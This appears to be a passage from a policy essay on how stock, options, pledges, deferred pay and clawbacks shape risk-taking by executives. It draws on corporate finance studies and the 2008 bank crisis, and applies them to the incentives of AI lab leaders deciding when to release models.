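Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a meeting on the day the documents came out, at which Altman and other executives answered employees' questions. The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It removed the wording from its standard exit contract and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. People with those agreements stayed bound, and they may have included senior staff with more to disclose.

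Less than two weeks later, a group of current and former employees publicly accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. They named the exit agreements as one of the ways it had discouraged warnings, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in the group, had left without signing one. The timing suggests that the clause had kept others from speaking, although several well-known safety researchers had just resigned and the publicity may have encouraged people to come forward.

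The change protected only vested stock. An employee who loses their job for raising a concern still forfeits any unvested stock. Long vesting periods keep leaders financially exposed to slow-moving harm, but they also increase how much staff stand to lose by speaking up. OpenAI's decision to let new employees' stock begin vesting immediately reduces that loss a little.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). The researchers said this would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Any company may need to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but labs alone currently decide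 what the public learns about their safety incidents (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). As long as that is true, a rule against sharing confidential material can also keep evidence of danger from the people exposed to it.

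## Concentrated stock, options and founders' stakes

Boards generally like a chief executive to own a lot of stock, because an owner loses money when the company does. A founder with most of their wealth in one company has a strong reason to avoid anything that could bankrupt it. But the founder loses the same amount whether or not the bankruptcy comes with harm to other people.

Suppose the leader in the early-release case, who has $20 billion of stock, must choose between two projects, each with a 5% chance of bankrupting the company. If it succeeds, the first would raise the company's value by 10%, and its failure would hurt only shareholders. The second would raise the value by 11%, but its failure would also do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. A risk-neutral leader would choose the second, gaining $1.09 billion on average instead of $0.9 billion. Doubling the leader's stake would double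 the extra gain from that choice.

A cautious leader with log utility and $1 billion of other wealth would refuse both projects if each had a 5% chance of failure. In this way, a concentrated stake can protect the public. If the chance were 2%, the same leader would accept either project but would still prefer the one that threatens everyone.

### How companies reacted to newly discovered carcinogens

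*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) provides the closest evidence on tail risk. It studies American companies whose workers had probably already handled a chemical when the government added it to its list of carcinogens. A listing exposed these companies to lawsuits and costly new rules. The typical potential liability was about 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median company's chance of financial distress 30-fold.

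Risky companies may choose to pay in options, so a link between options and risk is usually weak evidence that options cause risk-taking. In this study, boards had set executives' pay before anyone knew about the new danger. It compared 143 exposed companies with 341 others in similar industries, before and after chemicals were listed in 1985, 1989, 1991, 2000 and 2004. The exposure data described whole industries, so some of the 143 may never have used the listed chemical, which would make the measured effects too small.

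Boards responded within a year by making new pay less sensitive to the share price. Relative to the comparison companies, the delta of a chief executive's annual pay fell by about $12,900 and its vega by $7,600. The executives also reduced their own exposure by exercising about $2 million more in options than their counterparts in the year of the listing, and $1 million more the year after. Their older awards were harder to change, and the delta of their total holdings took four years to fall clearly and the vega six years.

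Shareholders had reason to accept this, because they wanted fewer new investments from a company that might soon owe large damages. Once the danger was known, boards and executives both acted to reduce what the executives had at stake, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping that stock will deter a catastrophe.

Because executives still held their older awards, Gormley and colleagues could compare those who already had many options with those who had few. Share prices at exposed companies became more volatile after a listing, and the increase was about 50% larger where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with higher vega did less to protect the company, making smaller cuts to debt and research and building up less cash. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business, a common way to spread risk. A higher delta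 was associated with larger cuts in debt and more cash.

The results for cash, research and acquisitions held up well when Gormley and colleagues controlled for each company's finances and the executive's age and tenure. The results for debt and overall volatility were weaker. The researchers could not fully rule out that bold executives seek jobs at companies that pay in options, though they considered this unlikely to explain the results.

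The study measured financial precautions, such as holding more cash, and not whether companies made their factories safer. Extra cash can help compensate people who get sick, but it does not remove a carcinogen from a factory. An AI lab that discovered a dangerous ability in a model it had already released would face a similar choice between withdrawing the model and preparing for lawsuits. Its leaders' stock would give them a financial reason to choose whichever did more for the share price.

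### Other tests of option pay

Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, found a similar pattern after hostile takeovers became harder in Delaware in the mid-1990s. Managers reduced their companies' risk by 6%, mainly at companies whose chief executive had a low vega, and this reduction cost shareholders money. In a 2006 working paper, Low estimated the reduction at more than 10% for the companies with low vega.

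This seems to conflict with Cziraki and Groen-Xu's finding that executives with more time left on their contracts take more risk. One possible explanation is that takeovers threaten managers who are too timid, while boards are more likely to dismiss managers after a visible failure. If so, managers would take less risk when protected from takeovers and more when protected from dismissal by the board.

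The accounting rule that led companies to speed up vesting in 2005 also discouraged them from granting new options. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Vega dropped sharply, but delta changed little because boards gave more restricted stock and bonuses instead. The paper found little evidence that companies became safer, as they should have if convex pay drives risk-taking.

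Several problems weaken their null result. Shue and Townsend point out that many companies replaced options with shares that vest only if the company meets a target, and such shares pay off much like options. The rule also applied to every company at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Gormley and colleagues add that companies had expected the change for years, and more than a hundred had begun counting options as an expense by 2002.

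Other researchers have used the same rule and found an effect. In *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang treat each company as a collection of businesses with different levels of risk. They find that companies that had relied heavily on options reduced their total risk by about 8% relative to others, mostly by opening safer lines of business and closing riskier ones. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* reports that oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the rule took effect.

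Shue and Townsend's own test uses option plans that boards set several years in advance. Some boards keep the dollar value of an executive's annual options fixed for about two years and then raise it. The date of the increase depends on the length of the previous cycle, so it should have little to do with how risky the company was about to become. Shue and Townsend found that a 10% increase in new options raised share price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the added volatility came from extra borrowing, and investment changed little.

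Options probably lead executives to take more risk, though the size of the effect depends on what researchers count as risk. Most of these studies measure risk to shareholders, which can rise without any product becoming more dangerous. For example, borrowing more makes a company's share price more volatile.

### Options and unsafe products

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied harm to customers instead. They tracked 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011, according to *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a summary from their university, Notre Dame. A company was more likely to recall a product if options had made up more of its chief executive's pay over the previous two years. *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) reports that the recalls covered both products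 that could cause death or serious harm and products whose effects were temporary or treatable.

Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes an estimate that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. The researchers suggested that options lead executives to favor speed and boldness over thoroughness, so more design and production mistakes get through.

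The study shows a correlation, which may arise because companies with ambitious new products both pay in options and make more mistakes. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. A company that tests its products carefully may find more faults, and so recall more products, than a careless company that leaves dangerous ones on sale.

The link between high vega and workplace violations avoids part of that problem, because it concerns breaches of the law rather than a company's decision to withdraw a product. The American Accounting Association's summary attributes the extra violations largely to cost-cutting, including lower safety spending and heavier workloads. The link was weaker where directors had fewer other commitments and could watch the company more closely. An AI lab that gave its testers less time and more models to check would be cutting costs in much the same way.

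### Large owners and founders

Several labs have owners powerful enough to set the company's course, whereas chief executives with options are usually employees. In *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), Luc Laeven and Ross Levine studied banks in 48 countries and found that they took more risk when shareholders had more power relative to managers, as they do when one owner holds a large stake. A large owner gains more directly from risk than a manager does. The effect of regulation also depended on ownership, so the same rule could be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another.

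The finding does not apply directly to a founder, because many large bank owners have other assets. Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura found in 2011 that European companies took more risk when their controlling owner had investments spread across many companies than when the owner had everything in one. This is consistent with the example of the leader with log utility.

Founders may also differ from hired managers in temperament. Wowak and colleagues found that founders who were still chief executives were "more or less immune" to the effect of options on recalls. They suggested that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own so many shares already that another option grant makes little difference. The hypothesis, as described in the NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, concerned how strongly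 founders respond to options, so the result alone does not show that founders run safer companies.

Other research finds that founders are bolder than other chief executives. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reported in 2009 that founder-run companies spent more on research and capital projects than other companies. In 2017 Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founders with hired chief executives at large and mid-sized American companies. The founders used more optimistic language and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high.

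That kind of confidence could easily outweigh the caution that comes from owning stock. In the early-release case, a risk-neutral leader who underestimated the danger by half would accept a true risk of up to 18.2%. Success may make such errors more common, since the founders of today's leading labs made large bets on AI that many others thought foolish, and the bets succeeded.

### Seven equal stakes

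Anthropic's founders hold nearly equal stakes, almost entirely in ordinary shares, so each would have the same risk-neutral break-even probability of 9.1% in the early-release case. Equal pay removes one source of pressure, because no founder can win a bigger award than the others by backing a faster schedule. But if six founders want to take a risk, the seventh has no financial reason to object, so any disagreement has to come from different beliefs about the danger or different values.

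Sharing control among seven people could still prevent some mistakes. Suppose each founder has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their errors were independent, a majority of the seven would make that mistake only about 13% of the time. In practice, people who have worked together for years and read the same test results will often make the same mistakes. And the founders vote jointly on electing directors, not on whether to release a model.

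The founders can sell or give away nearly all their stock without losing that vote. This protects the company from outside shareholders who might demand faster releases. But if the founders sell and spread the money across other investments, they will become more like the diversified owners in the study of European companies. They will have the same power as before but much less to lose from a failure.

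### Awards with distant targets

Elon Musk's SpaceX awards depend on very distant targets. A risky project can raise the chance of reaching such a target by a much larger proportion than it raises the share price.

Suppose the leader in the early-release case has $20 billion of stock and an award worth $60 billion if the company's value triples. The chance of that is 10% now and would be 15% after a successful early release. A successful release would add $2 billion to the value of the stock and $3 billion to the average value of the award. A disaster would cost the leader the $20 billion of stock and the award's current average value of $6 billion. The break-even probability of disaster is 5/31, or 16.1%, compared with 9.1% for the stock alone. For a hired executive with the same award and no stock, it would be 33%.

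That difference matters because these awards are spreading beyond founders. For example, the property company Opendoor hired Kaz Nejatian as chief executive with an award worth up to $2.8 billion (Gerut, 2025, *More CEOs demand ‘moonshot’ pay*). The pay consultant Todd Sirras told Gerut that the danger grows as such awards move from founders toward ordinary executives.

Companies have had poor results from very large awards. Larcker and colleagues found that five of the 16 chief executives whose awards had ended received nothing. The median company's shares lost 27.5% over the life of the award, while the S&P 500 typically gained about 33%. This does not prove that the awards caused the losses, since many of the companies were unproven or already lagging when they made the grants.

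Larcker and colleagues also warn that incentives rise sharply near each target, which could tempt an executive to push the share price past it. Dividing the award into smaller steps reduces the reward for reaching any one target. Airbnb divided its chief executive's 2020 award into ten equal parts, with price targets running from $125 to $485. If the executive decides the targets are out of reach, the award may stop motivating them, and the board will face pressure to set easier targets. An executive who expects the board to do this has even less to fear from a failed gamble.

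### A chief executive without stock

In the early-release case, a leader with no shares gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses nothing if the company fails, so there is no break-even probability to calculate. Sam Altman's small salary from OpenAI therefore gives him almost no reason to release early or to wait, and his decision depends instead on his ambition, reputation, outside investments and view of what AI will do for the world.

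Economists normally expect a manager without equity to be too timid, and Low's results fit this. But she studied managers at ordinary listed companies, who were not in a race like the one between the labs. Withholding stock from the chief executive also does not change the incentives of the staff and investors who hold it and can press for a release.

### What the 80% pledge changes

Promising to give away most of their stock, as Anthropic's seven founders have, does not by itself make risk-neutral founders less willing to gamble for a higher share price. If the leader in the early-release case pledged 80% of the $20 billion stake and cared nothing about the donated money, only $4 billion would count. A successful release would add $0.4 billion to that, and a disaster would cost all $4 billion. Both the gain and the loss are 80% smaller, so the risk-neutral break-even probability stays at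 9.1%.

For a cautious leader, the pledge raises it. With log utility and $1 billion outside the company, the wealth that counts is $5 billion without the release, $5.4 billion if it succeeds and $1 billion after a disaster. The leader is indifferent when

(1 − p) × ln 5.4 + p × ln 1 = ln 5

which gives a p of 4.6%, up from 2.9% without the pledge. The leader now depends less on the company, so its failure is less frightening.

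The pledge does weaken the overall financial motive. At a 5% chance of disaster, the risk-neutral leader's average gain from an early release drops from $0.9 billion to $0.18 billion. With less money at stake, conscience or fear of disgrace is more likely to stop the leader from releasing early.

But people who promise billions to charity presumably value what the money will do. The good a charity does may rise roughly in proportion to its budget, since a second billion dollars can buy about as many vaccines as the first. Suppose the leader still has log utility over their own wealth, but values every donated dollar as much as they would value an extra dollar of their own if they had $5 billion. Their utility is then ln(own wealth) + donation ÷ 5, with both amounts in billions of dollars, and the break-even probability rises to 7.6%. Caring about the gift makes this leader more willing to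 gamble, because most of the money at stake would go to charity, and they are nearly risk-neutral about that money.

The timing of the gift matters even more, because a disaster could not reduce the value of the donation if the charity had already sold the shares at the higher price.

| The pledged 80% | Risk-neutral leader | Leader with log utility over own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 9.1% | 2.9% |
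| Pledged, and the leader places no value on it | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Pledged and valued, with the charity's shares still unsold | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Pledged and valued, but the charity sells before the harm appears | 45.5% | 23.5% |

The last row is an argument for charities to keep donated shares for some years, though they would then bear the risk that the company fails. Charities also have good reasons to sell, because selling lets them help people sooner and more reliably.

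These figures are for a leader who cares about the people the charity would help but not about the people a disaster would hurt. Someone who gives out of concern for strangers would probably count both. If a risk-neutral leader who kept all their stock weighted everyone else's gains and losses at one hundredth of their own, the break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to 2.5%.

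## What bankers' pay shows about the 2008 crisis

In the years before 2008, many banks borrowed heavily to make or buy home loans, including "subprime" loans to people with poor credit records. When house prices fell, the losses spread through the whole industry. The investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008. Its rival Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September, which set off a worldwide panic.

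Many officials blamed bankers' pay, and governments rewrote the rules for it. Economists still disagree about whether pay was at fault. The main explanations lead to different expectations about who held stock, who sold it and which banks did worst:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Executives had too little at stake alongside their shareholders | Banks did worse if their leaders owned less stock or earned larger bonuses |
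| Executives could cash in on short-term results | Leaders took out large sums before the crash and kept them |
| Executives misjudged the danger | Leaders held on to their stock and lost heavily |
| Shareholders wanted the risk | Banks did no better when their leaders owned more stock |

More than one of these can be true, since an executive who gains from a risk may also underestimate it.

### Chief executives who lost money with their shareholders

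*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared 95 American banks, using each chief executive's holdings and pay at the end of 2006 and the bank's share performance from July 2007 to December 2008. The chief executives held an average of $87.5 million in stock and options, and the median was $35.6 million. A typical chief executive's holdings were worth about eight times a year's pay.

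Banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did worse during the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if weak ties to shareholders had caused the trouble. A chief executive's delta is the amount they gain from a 1% rise in the share price. When delta was one standard deviation higher, which meant having nearly five times as much money at stake, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less during the crisis, and its return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower.

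Larger cash bonuses were associated with lower returns, but the association disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for each bank's size and its share price relative to its book value. Vega, which measures how much an executive gains from a more volatile share price, did not predict worse returns either.

The chief executives also lost a lot of their own money. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median $5.1 million, and their options lost value too. More than three quarters reported no share sales during the crisis apart from those tied to exercising options, and a search of the filings found no chief executive who had hedged. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that poor alignment with shareholders cannot be blamed for the crisis. They think the executives took risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

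The evidence against the first explanation is fairly strong, but the evidence that alignment made things worse is weaker. A boom raises the dollar value of a chief executive's stake. The chief executives with the most valuable stakes in 2006 may therefore have been those whose banks had already profited most from risky lending. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, which a rising share price does not inflate, had no statistically significant link to share returns.

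The result for options has a similar weakness. At the end of 2006, the share price was above the fixed purchase price for 88% of the options that banks had granted. Options with a low purchase price behave much like shares, so the banks may have differed too little in this respect for the test to detect an effect.

Comparing banks also cannot reveal a fault they all shared. If every bank paid its leaders for short-term profit, that pay could have made the whole industry more reckless without explaining why some banks did worse than others.

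### What the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out

James Cayne, Bear Stearns' chief executive until January 2008, sold his 5.6 million shares for $61 million when the bank collapsed. The shares had been worth $963 million at their peak 14 months earlier. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost about $931 million from the peak. Newspaper commentators cited losses like these as proof that pay had not caused the crisis.

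Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, went back to 2000 and counted the money that each bank's top five executives had already taken out. These are their totals, in 2009 dollars and without salaries:

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
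| Stock left after the collapse | $29 million | None |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Total minus opening holdings | $664 million | $413 million |

The executives kept all of their bonuses, although the record profits on which the bonuses were based had largely disappeared. Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment.

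Both banks made executives wait five years before they could sell most stock awards. This did little to stop regular selling, because the executives had served long enough that another batch became available to sell each year. After five years under such a rule, an executive who receives $20 million of stock every year will have $100 million locked up and $20 million to sell annually. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise as soon as the share price passed certain levels, which usually happened within a year. Between 2000 and 2007, Lehman's team sold 23.5 million shares, and it still held 18.8 million when the bank failed. Bear's team sold 8.1 million and held 6.8 million. These figures leave out one executive at each bank whose 2008 holdings were not public.

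The team totals combine very different individual results. Cayne sold fewer shares than he kept, and his total exceeded his opening stake by only about $28 million, compared with $222 million for Fuld.

### How both accounts can be true

A bank executive can cash out hundreds of millions of dollars over eight years and then lose even more on paper in the ninth. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured executives' losses from the end of 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues measured both gains and losses from 2000. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the risk was worth taking for the executive, because that depends on what the same person would have earned running a safer bank.

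Suppose an executive would end the decade with $450 million under a cautious strategy. Under a risky one, they take out $400 million during the boom and hold $600 million of stock at the peak. If the strategy keeps working, they have $1 billion. If the bank collapses, newspapers report a loss of $600 million, but the executive is only $50 million worse off than under the cautious strategy. Because they stand to gain $550 million or lose $50 million, the risky strategy has the higher expected payoff unless the probability of collapse exceeds 92%. If they had held the whole $1 billion in stock, that threshold would be 55%, because a collapse would leave them $450 million worse off.

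These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what Lehman's leaders would have earned if the bank had taken less risk. But a large fall from peak wealth is weak evidence of good incentives when the risk helped create that wealth.

The executives' decision to keep so much stock shows only that they did not expect a collapse soon. Someone who put the chance of collapse at 3% a year might reasonably keep the stock. If it returned 12% in every year without a collapse and became worthless in a collapse, its expected return would be 8.6% a year. Over ten years, though, the bank would have a 26% chance of collapsing.

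Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives may have seen no danger, in which case their incentives made no difference. The paper shows that the leaders had a reason to favor short-term results but does not claim to show that they acted on it. A study of two banks chosen because they failed could hardly show more, since banks that survived may have paid their leaders in the same way. Checking this requires a larger sample.

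### Fourteen large institutions

Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation*, studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions. Their 2011 draft explains how executives could profit from a project they knew was bad. Each year, the project has a five-in-six chance of earning $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion, for an average loss of $417 million a year. Investors believe the loss would be only $1 billion, which would make the project worth an average of $250 million a year, so the share price rises. The project has a 58% chance of avoiding the loss for three years, and the chief executive can sell stock during that time.

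Between 2000 and 2008, the chief executives of the 14 institutions sold their own company's shares 2,048 times, for $3.47 billion, and bought them on the open market 73 times, for $36 million. They also spent $1.66 billion exercising options, usually to sell the shares at once. Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge that people who receive much of their pay in stock and want to diversify normally sell far more than they buy.

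They then asked whether the chief executives had taken out more than they lost in 2008. The answer depends on the starting date:

| Counting from | Cash from pay and net share sales | Loss on shares in 2008 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $2,662 million | $2,013 million | +$649 million |
| 2002 | $2,065 million | $2,013 million | +$52 million |
| 2004 | $1,601 million | $2,013 million | −$412 million |

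Bhagat and Bolton prefer to start counting in 2000, around when banks began to issue many more securities backed by subprime loans. If the decisive bets came later, the executives as a group lost money over the relevant period. With Lehman excluded, though, their total is positive even when counted from 2004.

The result depends as much on the method of counting as on the date. Bhagat and Bolton calculate that Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, lost $311 million from 2000 to 2008, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that he made a large net gain. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the value of what he owned in 2000. Bhagat and Bolton instead subtract what his shares lost in 2008, which includes gains from the boom that he never cashed in.

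The difference also doesn't distinguish the banks that failed from those that survived. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo both survived, though the difference was negative at Goldman Sachs and positive at Wells Fargo.

Between 2000 and 2008, the median chief executive of the 14 larger institutions made net sales of shares worth 60% of their opening stake. The figure was 18% at 49 smaller lenders that later took government rescue money, and 4% at 37 that took none. Shareholders did best at the lenders that took none.

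That pattern fits the idea that cashing out encourages risk-taking. But the 14 companies were also far larger, and large companies may give their executives more stock to sell. Bhagat and Bolton chose these companies for their part in the crisis, so they may not be typical.

Bhagat and Bolton are wrong to treat executives' profits, alongside shareholders' losses, as evidence that the danger was foreseen. An executive who sold some stock every year only to diversify would also have come out ahead, even if the crash took them completely by surprise. Bhagat and Bolton wrote in their draft that pay incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking, but in the published 2014 version they wrote, more carefully, that the two "are correlated".

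### Do risky firms simply pay more?

High pay and high risk could go together even if pay has no effect on anyone's decisions. In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) assume that managers dislike risk and must hold stock in their company. Under this selection explanation, some firms are risky to begin with and must pay more to attract and keep managers.

In their model, the extra pay she needs is

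½ × γ × (variance of the value of her stake)

where γ measures her dislike of risk. Suppose she holds $20 million of stock and γ is 0.05 per million dollars. At a company whose value typically swings by 20% a year, she needs about $0.4 million extra. If the swings double to 40%, she needs $1.6 million, four times as much.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with 2,631 yearly records from 349 American financial firms between 1992 and 2008. They compared the pay of top executives at firms of similar size and type and sorted the firms into fifths, from 1 for the lowest paid to 5 for the highest. Bear Stearns and the mortgage lender Countrywide averaged 4.9, the insurer AIG 4.4 and Lehman 4.3. JPMorgan averaged 2.2 and Berkshire Hathaway 1.0. These averages don't establish that pay caused the disasters, since Goldman Sachs, which avoided collapse, averaged 4.1.

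Pay was higher at firms that had already been risky. A firm's beta measures how strongly its shares move with the stock market. When a firm's beta was one standard deviation higher, its executives' pay the next year was 0.27 standard deviations higher. Even the beta from a firm's first year on the stock market predicted its executives' pay many years later. The percentage of the firm that executives owned did not vary with the previous year's risk.

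This is a serious problem for the claim that the link between pay and risk proves pay caused the risk. It does not prove the reverse, because both pay and risk change slowly. Among firms with first-year data, the median firm went public in 1987, but the pay records begin in 1992, so a firm could have had an aggressive pay plan from the start without the researchers seeing it.

Cheng and colleagues also found no clear link between high pay and signs that managers had captured the board. Professional investors owned larger shares of the risky firms. Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* describes the bosses in this account as highly paid servants who do what shareholders want.

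Shareholders had good reason to want risk, because banks run mostly on borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $7 billion from shareholders and $93 billion of debt, roughly the proportions in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. It can make a bet that would earn $2 billion or lose $50 billion. The shareholders can lose only their $7 billion, so they gain on average if the probability of losing is below 2/9, or 22%. The shareholders and lenders together gain on average only if it is below 2/52, or 3.8%.

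Lenders who understood this would demand higher interest or refuse to lend. Many bank creditors had little reason to check, since the government insured ordinary deposits and might rescue a large bank. A chief executive who served shareholders faithfully would then have taken risks at taxpayers' expense.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are consistent with this, because deposit-taking banks with more capital did better. Each extra percentage point in the main regulatory capital ratio went with returns about 3.8 points higher. But capital also helps a bank survive bad luck, so the result cannot show that shareholders with more to lose chose safer loans.

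### Did boards try to limit the risk?

If shareholders wanted risk, boards may have designed pay to encourage it. DeYoung, Peng and Yan (2013), in *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks*, found that large commercial banks gave their chief executives stronger contractual incentives to take risk from around 2000, when deregulation opened up new ways to grow. The executives responded to these incentives, especially at the larger banks, which were best able to use the new opportunities.

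The 2010 working paper by DeYoung and colleagues uses data from 1994 to 2006, so the crash itself does not shape the results. The researchers tested whether pay affected risk and whether risk affected pay, and found that boards weakened CEOs' risk-taking incentives when a bank's risk was above average. But they did not find this at the largest banks, DeYoung said in the University of Kansas' *Professor examines risk-taking incentives of bank CEOs prior to financial crisis* (2012). He argued that governments should step in only if pay raises risk and boards fail to correct it. In his study, pay raised risk at banks of all sizes, so the largest banks met both conditions.

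This is better evidence than a comparison of pay with losses in a single crisis, because it covers the decisions made before the losses. But deregulation gave banks more chances to take risks at the same time as boards changed the contracts. Researchers need a statistical model to separate the two effects, and they can still mistake a response to new opportunities for a response to pay.

Other studies disagree about which kind of pay was dangerous. *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012) used records from 242 banks between 1993 and 2011, and found that banks whose chief executives held more valuable options took more risk, failed more often and did worse in the crisis. The effect came from options that the executives could already exercise, which fits the worry about cashing out. But a boom raises the value of options as well as shares, so the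 riskiest banks would have had the most valuable options by 2006 even if the options had not caused the risk-taking.

Kogut and Harnal, in *Did executive compensation encourage extreme risk taking financial institutions*, report that stock and option pay raised the chance of default at 117 financial firms, while cash bonuses lowered it. By contrast, *Bank executive compensation structure, risk taking and the financial crisis* finds more risk at banks that relied more on incentive pay, whether short-term or long-term.

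Together, these studies make it likely that pay added to the risks banks took, but they give no reliable estimate of how much. Their most consistent finding is that giving bank leaders a larger stake alongside shareholders did not protect the banks.

### What carries over to AI labs

Mehran and Tracy (2016) conclude in *Deferred Cash Compensation* that running a bank for its shareholders may conflict with society's interests, particularly when there is a government safety net. A lab has a similar conflict even without a safety net, as the gap between 9.1% and 1.3% in the early-release case showed. A board that responded to a near miss by granting the lab's leaders more stock would leave that gap unchanged.

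People might later misjudge lab leaders by their paper losses, as some misjudged bankers after 2008. Each of Anthropic's founders has sold about $280 million of stock and still holds about $20 billion. If the company failed next month, each would lose more than 20 times what Fuld lost, and commentators could say again that nobody with so much at stake would knowingly take a bad risk.

That argument would be reasonable for a decision made now, when a founder has $20 billion to lose, but much weaker for decisions made years ago, when founders' stakes were worth far less. Suppose a founder would have ended up with $2 billion by building models more slowly. Building them faster would have left the founder with about $20.3 billion if it succeeded and the $280 million if it failed. The faster pace would have had the higher expected payoff unless the chance of failure exceeded 91%, even though failure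 would have meant a paper loss of about $20 billion.

Cheng and colleagues' argument also applies to labs. A risky lab may have to offer more stock to attract people, and investors who like risk may choose to fund it. If the most reckless lab paid the most, that alone would not show that its pay had made it reckless.

Unlike the banks of 2008, AI labs borrow little compared with what their shares are worth. Anthropic's shares were worth more than $1 trillion after its listing, so its shareholders would absorb a $50 billion loss that would have wiped out almost any bank in 2008. Lab leaders who act for their shareholders should therefore be more careful about ordinary business losses than bankers were. Shareholders escape part of the loss only when the harm exceeds what the company is worth.

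Banks and AI labs also differ in who bears the rest of the loss. A bank's lenders chose to lend to it, while people harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with the lab. Where deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout made lenders careless, regulators tried to compensate with capital requirements and inspections. No government has promised to rescue an AI lab, though governments would probably bear much of the cost of a catastrophe.

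Finally, bank losses came in dollars, so within two years researchers could rank 95 banks by how badly they had done. Even then, they drew opposite conclusions from the same executives' records. An AI disaster might kill people or damage many companies at once, and researchers would have only a few labs to compare.

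## Deferred pay, clawback and debt-like pay

Britain was the first country to change its rules on bankers' pay after the 2008 crisis. Its Remuneration Code of 2010 made banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for several years. If serious losses or misconduct came to light in that time, the bank could cancel the unpaid part. Under a similar rule, a leader of an AI lab would lose pay for releasing a dangerous model even if the danger took years to appear.

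### Britain's rules and their easing in 2025

The British rules apply to "material risk takers", the people whose decisions can seriously damage a bank. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) reports that banks at first had to defer at least 40% of these people's bonuses, or 60% in some cases, for three to five years. Most banks chose three years. In 2016 regulators raised the minimum to five or seven years for some senior staff, because bad decisions were taking longer than three years to come to light. Banks could also claw back bonuses for seven to ten years after awarding them.

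In October 2025 regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) also reduced how much banks must defer and let them pay it out sooner. A bank used to hold back £600,000 of a top manager's £1 million bonus and release it between the third year and the seventh. It now has to hold back only £468,000 and can release a quarter of that each year.

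The regulators looked at how long banks had taken to discover the bad results of past decisions. Banks had discovered about 70% within four years, but less than half within three. By the end of the third year, a bank may have released three quarters of the deferred money with most of the problems still undiscovered. In the example, only £117,000 of the £1 million would remain. The 70% figure may also be too high, because banks have yet to discover the slowest-emerging problems from recent years.

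The Prudential Regulation Authority argues that other rules make up for the shorter deferral period. Banks should freeze a person's deferred pay during an investigation, and they may cut bonuses from other years if they have already paid the relevant one. They must also consider cutting the pay of managers above that person. But the regulators also said they wanted to help British banks compete for staff.

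### The American clawback rule

The US rule is narrower and covers only pay based on wrong accounts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains that recovery is "no-fault", so an executive must repay the money even if someone else made the mistake or the executive has since left the company. The rule also covers "little r" restatements, which correct errors too small to make the earlier accounts seriously misleading.

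The company recovers only the excess. If a chief executive received a $2 million bonus but would have received $1.5 million based on the corrected profits, she repays $500,000. The board must recover the money and cannot quietly let a popular executive keep it, a feature worth copying at a lab.

### What pay rules did to banks

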